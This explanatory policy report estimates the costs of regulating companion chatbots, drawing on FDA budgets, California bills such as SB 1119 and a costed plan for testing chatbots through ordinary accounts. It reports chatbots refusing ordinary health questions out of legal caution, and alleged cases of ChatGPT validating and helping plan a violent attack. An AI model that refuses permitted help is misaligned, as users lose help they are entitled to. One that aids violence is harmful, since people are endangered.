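The budgets of food, product and drug regulators are public, and the figures are fairly reliable. The budget figures for chatbot oversight are mostly guesses by officials who have little data. Neither set of figures includes what companies spend on compliance or what users lose in privacy or useful answers.

### What existing regulators spend

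FDA officials told GAO in 2024 that an inspection cost $28,600 on average at a high-risk domestic food plant, $14,900 at other domestic plants and $38,700 at foreign ones. At those prices, inspecting every domestic plant as often as the law requires would cost about $335 million a year. Meeting the target of 19,200 foreign inspections would cost about $740 million, more than 60% of what FDA spent on food and cosmetics in fiscal year 2023. FDA averaged 917 foreign inspections a year, which would cost about $35 million.

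Some spending on inspections achieves very little. Nearly a third of the domestic inspections that FDA counted towards its targets were only attempts, for example because the plant was not operating that day. This is seldom a problem with chatbots, which a tester with an account can use at almost any time.

Keeping inspectors on site constantly costs much more. FSIS spends roughly $1.2 billion a year overseeing meat and poultry, or about $170,000 per establishment, and plants pay extra for inspectors' overtime. The CPSC had only about $151 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee nearly all household goods, which helps explain why it depends on companies to report their own defects.

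Taxpayers fund almost all food oversight, while industry pays for most drug oversight. GAO's *FDA’s Oversight Responsibilities* gives the split for fiscal year 2023:

| FDA product area | From taxes | From industry fees |
|---|---|---|
| Human food and cosmetics | $1,196 million | $0.03 million |
| Human drugs | $761 million | $1,479 million |
| Medical devices | $450 million | $298 million |
| Tobacco | None | $693 million |

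The drug figures include the review of new medicines as well as safety monitoring, so they overstate what surveillance alone costs.

The rules on who pays a fee and what it may fund matter as much as its size. FDA may use prescription drug fees to monitor medicines already on sale, but it may use device fees for only a narrow set of monitoring tasks. E-cigarette makers pay no tobacco fees, although FDA regulates their products, because Congress left e-cigarettes off the list of products that owe fees. A levy on chatbot operators could leave too little money for monitoring after release if legislators tied it to approvals before release, and it could miss new kinds of product if they tied it to today's.

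FDA also negotiates performance goals, typically deadlines for reviewing applications, with the industries that pay most of its fees. Companies therefore have some influence over what their fees pay for. They have less influence than the plants in Gujarat, which each chose their own auditor, but a chatbot regulator would be safer with a levy that operators could not negotiate.

Funding does not guarantee enough staff, either. Fees paid for all of FDA's tobacco work, but the agency struggled to hire and keep people, and in October 2022 more than 50,000 tobacco products were on sale pending its decisions.

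### What California expected to pay

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) gives no total cost for the bill that became Adam's Law. It predicts "significant" one-time costs for the Attorney General to write regulations and "major" yearly costs for a public report on the audits. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), on a nearly identical bill, is a little more specific, although California's Department of Justice could not provide an estimate. The closest thing to an actual figure is for AB 1064, an earlier chatbot bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025.

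| Bill | Task | Official estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2023 | Writing audit regulations | At least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, once |
| AB 2023 | Enforcement, if the department hires staff for it | At least the low hundreds of thousands a year |
| AB 1064 | Enforcement | $280,000 in the first year, then $507,000 a year |
| SB 243 | Collecting and publishing operators' yearly reports | Minor; existing staff can do it |

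The AB 1064 figures come from a Department of Finance official's testimony, reported by GovTech. The money would have paid for one lawyer, one legal secretary and $100,000 of expert advice, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). One lawyer might pursue a small companion app but would be badly outnumbered against OpenAI or Google.

None of these figures applies to Adam's Law as enacted. Legislators removed the two tasks the Senate committee had singled out, the audit regulations and the yearly report, so the cost to the state should be lower. The Attorney General still has to run a complaints channel and decide which cases to bring. The Assembly committee noted that the department would probably have no enforcement costs if it brought no cases, so a low estimate may mean that the state expects to do very little enforcement.

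Trials would also cost the courts about $1,000 an hour, or $10,500 for an eight-hour day, according to the committees. At those rates, a 20-day trial would cost the state roughly $160,000 to $210,000. Nobody has estimated how many trials there will be.

### A budget for testing 100 chatbots

No government has published the cost of a programme that regularly tests chatbots through ordinary accounts, but the number of conversations it would need can be roughly estimated. The Senate committee cited an estimate of over 100 companion apps in active use worldwide. If a regulator tested 100 services four times a year, with 3,000 conversations each time, it would run 1.2 million conversations a year. Each round of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations.

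This estimate assumes that each conversation has 20 exchanges of about 300 tokens (a token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word). One AI model plays the user and another scores the transcript. The model playing the user must reread the conversation before each message, so together the two models read about 65,000 tokens and write about 1,500. At an assumed $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, running both models costs about 15 cents per conversation.

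If one conversation in 1,000 contains a real failure, and the scoring model catches all of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags about 13,200 conversations for human review. Two clinicians read each one, taking 20 minutes at $100 an hour. One clinician also reads a random 1% of the unflagged conversations to check for failures the model missed.

| Item | Assumed cost per conversation | Total per year |
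|---|---|---|
| Playing the user and scoring | $0.15 | $180,000 |
| Accounts, phone numbers and automated browsers | $0.50 | $600,000 |
| Reading flagged conversations | $67 | $880,000 |
| Reading a sample of the others | $33 | $400,000 |
| Total | | $2.1 million |

Human reading makes up more than 60% of the total, although people read only about 2% of the conversations. If one clinician read each conversation, reading alone would cost $40 million. The cost also rises quickly when chatbots perform badly. If 15% of conversations contained a harmful reply, reading every flagged conversation would cost about $12.7 million. A regulator can tell that a chatbot has failed without reading 450 bad conversations. Having clinicians read a random sample of at most 100 flagged conversations per round would cap this cost at $2.7 million.

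Lengthening conversations to 100 exchanges raises the cost of the AI models about twentyfold, to $3.7 million, because the models process the earlier text again at each exchange. Many suppliers discount this repeated text. The cost of human review rises fivefold, to $6.4 million. A sensible programme would use long conversations for only some of its tests.

Hiring ten permanent staff at $200,000 each to design the tests and deal with companies would bring the basic programme to about $4.1 million a year. That is roughly $10,000 per service per round, less than the FDA spends on a routine visit to a low-risk food plant. The prices are assumptions and could easily be wrong by half, but even twice the total would be about 5% of the CPSC's budget.

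### What companies pay

Published estimates of the cost of a chatbot audit are hard to find. The closest official figures come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. It estimated that complying with the rules for high-risk systems would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. The study behind it estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. These estimates were made before any company had paid such costs, and most chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act. The figures still show why company size matters, since a company with one product pays as much for the management system as a company with 20.

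The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) reports that the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, objected that the bill's yearly risk assessments and independent audits would impose disproportionate costs. TechNet, a technology trade association, argued that audits expose proprietary information and are not necessarily better for safety than a company's own checks. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that European audits were expensive and had led to "a continuous loop of auditing".

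CalChamber's *AB 2023 (Wicks, Bauer Kahan) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the twin bill an important step in the right direction and asked for amendments. Legislators then gave companies much of what they wanted, including the temporary exemption for smaller companies and less frequent audits, which the campaign group Oakland Privacy had also requested. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, an audit costing as much as $1 million would take about 0.1% of two years' revenue.

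Risk assessments are a bigger burden for small operators, because the exemption does not cover them. If an assessment takes two people two weeks at $100 an hour, and a company substantially modifies its chatbot six times a year, the assessments cost $96,000 a year. That is negligible for OpenAI, but for a company of five people it could be half the annual cost of an engineer. The state could reduce this cost by publishing a template and a free set of test conversations, although companies might then train their chatbots to pass those tests.

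Companies worry more about penalties than paperwork. With penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child, a negligent fault that affected 10,000 children could cost a company $50 million, enough to close most companion apps. The chamber also argued that nobody could reliably apply a standard such as severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child", because children differ so much in age and resilience. A company that cannot tell what the law forbids may spend heavily on lawyers or leave the market.

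### Do companies leave?

Strict rules have driven some products off the market elsewhere. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019, around the introduction of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They estimated that the law led about a third of available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. Because the law affected apps throughout the store, they had no clean comparison group and relied heavily on timing. Their estimate of consumers' losses also excludes gains in privacy. Still, a change this large is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that the main loss from strict rules may be products that companies never launch.

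The EU's 2017 medical device law delayed certification more than it drove products off the market, at least at first. It required new certificates for devices already on sale, but too few notified bodies were ready to issue them. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, to prevent shortages of devices. Manufacturers told trade associations that they planned to drop products, though they had an interest in longer deadlines. California could also have too few auditors ready, because the first audits and the register of auditors are due on the same day.

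The cheapest way for chatbot companies to comply may be to exclude children, as Character.AI did from open-ended chat. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban on the use of these products by minors". Whether exclusion harms minors depends on the product. Losing a homework assistant harms a 16-year-old in a way that losing a chatbot built for romance probably does not.

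### Harm also has a price

When companies complain about the cost of oversight, they leave out what their users already pay. One parent told the attorneys general that a chatbot had encouraged a teenager to stop taking medication. When that happens, the family pays for the treatment and lives with the consequences. Without regulation or lawsuits, the operator pays nothing, so its accounts understate the cost of an unsafe chatbot.

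American agencies routinely put a dollar value on preventing a death when they judge whether a rule is worthwhile. The Department of Transportation uses more than $13 million. By that measure, the $4.1 million testing programme would justify its cost if it prevented one death every three years. If companies spent another $100 million a year on compliance, the rules would have to prevent about eight deaths a year, or an equivalent amount of injury and illness, to justify the total cost.

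That seems achievable, but a drop of eight deaths would be far too small to detect in statistics on chatbot users. A regulator would have to judge the rules by whether dangerous replies became rarer, and accept some uncertainty about how many lives that saved. It should also subtract any harm the rules cause, most of which falls on users.

### Checking users' ages

Protections for children require operators to know which users are children, and how much privacy users lose depends on how operators find out. California's method is fairly unintrusive. From 2027, a parent who sets up a child's phone or computer can enter the child's age, and the device then signals to each app only which of four age groups the user is in. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a developer that receives this signal is legally treated as knowing the user's age group, even if it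 deliberately ignores the signal. The operator never sees a passport or a face, and small companies do not have to build a system for checking ages. But the signal is only as accurate as the age entered, and a child who borrows an adult's phone will appear to be an adult.

Identity documents are harder to fake than other proof of age, but collecting them is riskier for users. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor had used to handle disputes about age. A similar leak from a companion chatbot could link users' names to their conversations about sex, debt or suicide.

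Software that guesses age from behaviour spares most people from showing documents, but even a small error rate affects many adults. If 900 million of ChatGPT's weekly users are adults and the software mistakes 2% of them for children, 18 million adults must either prove their age or accept the children's version.

### Who reads the conversations

Investigations and lawsuits can intrude on users' privacy, while test conversations don't, because no real user takes part. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The users had no part in the dispute, and a conversation that describes someone's job, town and illness can identify them even without their name.

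Deleting conversations protects users but destroys evidence. The July version of SB 1119 would have made children's chatbots delete conversations from the operator's systems within 48 hours by default. A parent who noticed a change in a child after three weeks might have had nothing to show an investigator. Operators could keep conversations encrypted for a few months and open them only after a complaint, though hackers and litigants could still seek them.

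### Telling parents and the police

An 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but it did not tell the Canadian police, and she opened another account. Court filings allege that ChatGPT validated her violent ideas and helped her plan the attack. The case is a strong argument for reporting users who seem dangerous. Two months before the attack, the 42 attorneys general had asked companies to publish rules for when they would alert police, parents or mental health professionals.

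Very few people who write about violence intend to commit it. Suppose 1,000 of a billion users are planning an attack, and a detection system catches 90% of them but also flags one in 10,000 other users. It would flag 900 planners and about 100,000 others, including novelists, gamers and people who are briefly angry. Staff would have to read all these conversations before calling anyone, and each mistake could send armed officers to the home of someone in distress. Requiring strong evidence, such as a named target and a sign of preparation, would spare most of these people but miss some attackers.

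Alerts to parents involve less force and affect far more users. The July version of SB 1119 required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of harm, and to warn the child in advance that this could happen. The warning is fair to the child but may stop the child from saying anything.

Research on doctors suggests this effect is real. In a 1997 randomised trial by Ford and colleagues, 562 high school students listened to a recording of a doctor's appointment and imagined being the patient. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 46.5% said they were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% when the doctor did not mention it. The figures may not apply to real conversations with a chatbot, since the students only imagined the visit and a chatbot is not a doctor. Teenagers might care more about confidentiality with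 a chatbot, because privacy is often why they chose it.

Alerting parents can still be worthwhile if it makes some teenagers stop confiding in a chatbot. Suppose 1,000 suicidal teenagers would confide in one, and 20% of them would get help without an alert, compared with 40% if a parent were alerted. Alerts would get help to more of them as long as fewer than half stopped confiding. The tradeoff is worse for teenagers who are afraid of their parents, so operators should be able to contact another trusted adult or a crisis service instead.

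### Over-cautious answers and lost benefits

An operator that can be penalized for harmful replies but not for unhelpful ones has a reason to make its chatbot refuse too often. The Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 1119's ban on attempts to "diagnose or treat" a child did not separate harmful conduct from ordinary good-faith conversation. An operator wary of the ban might have its chatbot refuse to tell a 15-year-old with a rash whether to see a doctor. After a few such answers, the teenager may switch to an app with weaker safeguards.

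Time limits can also deprive users of help. TechNet objected that they would apply even to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. A limit of two hours a day may be welcome for teenagers who use a chatbot mainly for company, but it may also take something valuable from lonely or ill users, since some of the Danish psychiatric patients seemed to benefit from their chatbots. No study has yet measured how much help users lose under rules like these. Regulators could begin by testing chatbots for needless refusals as well as dangerous replies.

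### Does the First Amendment protect chatbot output?

American courts have not decided whether the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, protects what a chatbot writes. The best-known ruling came in the case over the February 2024 death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old Character.AI user. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage and let the product liability claims proceed. The Assembly committee describes the ruling as a rejection of the company's free-speech defence, but the judge also allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The case settled, so no appeal court reviewed the decision. The committee notes that companies are making similar arguments in other pending cases, which could produce a binding answer.

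The Supreme Court came close to the question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The majority indicated that the First Amendment generally protects a platform's editorial choices even when an algorithm carries them out. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the protection might weaken when an AI system makes the choice, because no person has decided what to express. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar argument by analogy, saying that restricting the speech of Frankenstein's monster is unlikely to violate Dr Frankenstein's rights.

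This argument is strongest for replies that nobody at the company intended and weaker when staff carefully shape a chatbot to express particular views. It also does not defeat claims based on users' own rights. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, holding that games are protected speech and that children have a right to them. In 2025, however, it upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites, even though the checks burden adults. That decision helps states defend age checks for sexual chatbots more than for general assistants.

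Reporting rules also face the objection that the state may not force companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a Californian requirement for online services to assess the risk that children would see harmful content, because it made companies give opinions on controversial speech. Adam's Law also requires risk assessments, and companies could challenge them on the same ground. The state could reply that it asks for test results on a product's behaviour and for steps against physical and psychological harm. According to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an early version of that bill also raised concerns about compelled speech, partly because it required reports on the content of conversations. The enacted law requires a narrower report, which is easier to defend but gives the state much less information.

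Bans on flattery are probably the most open to legal challenge, because they restrict what a chatbot says and how agreeable it is. The American Innovators Network called SB 1119's ban on excessive flattery too vague to follow and an invitation to censorship. If a company sues over the law, California's Department of Justice will have to pay for the defence, and neither appropriations committee estimated that cost.
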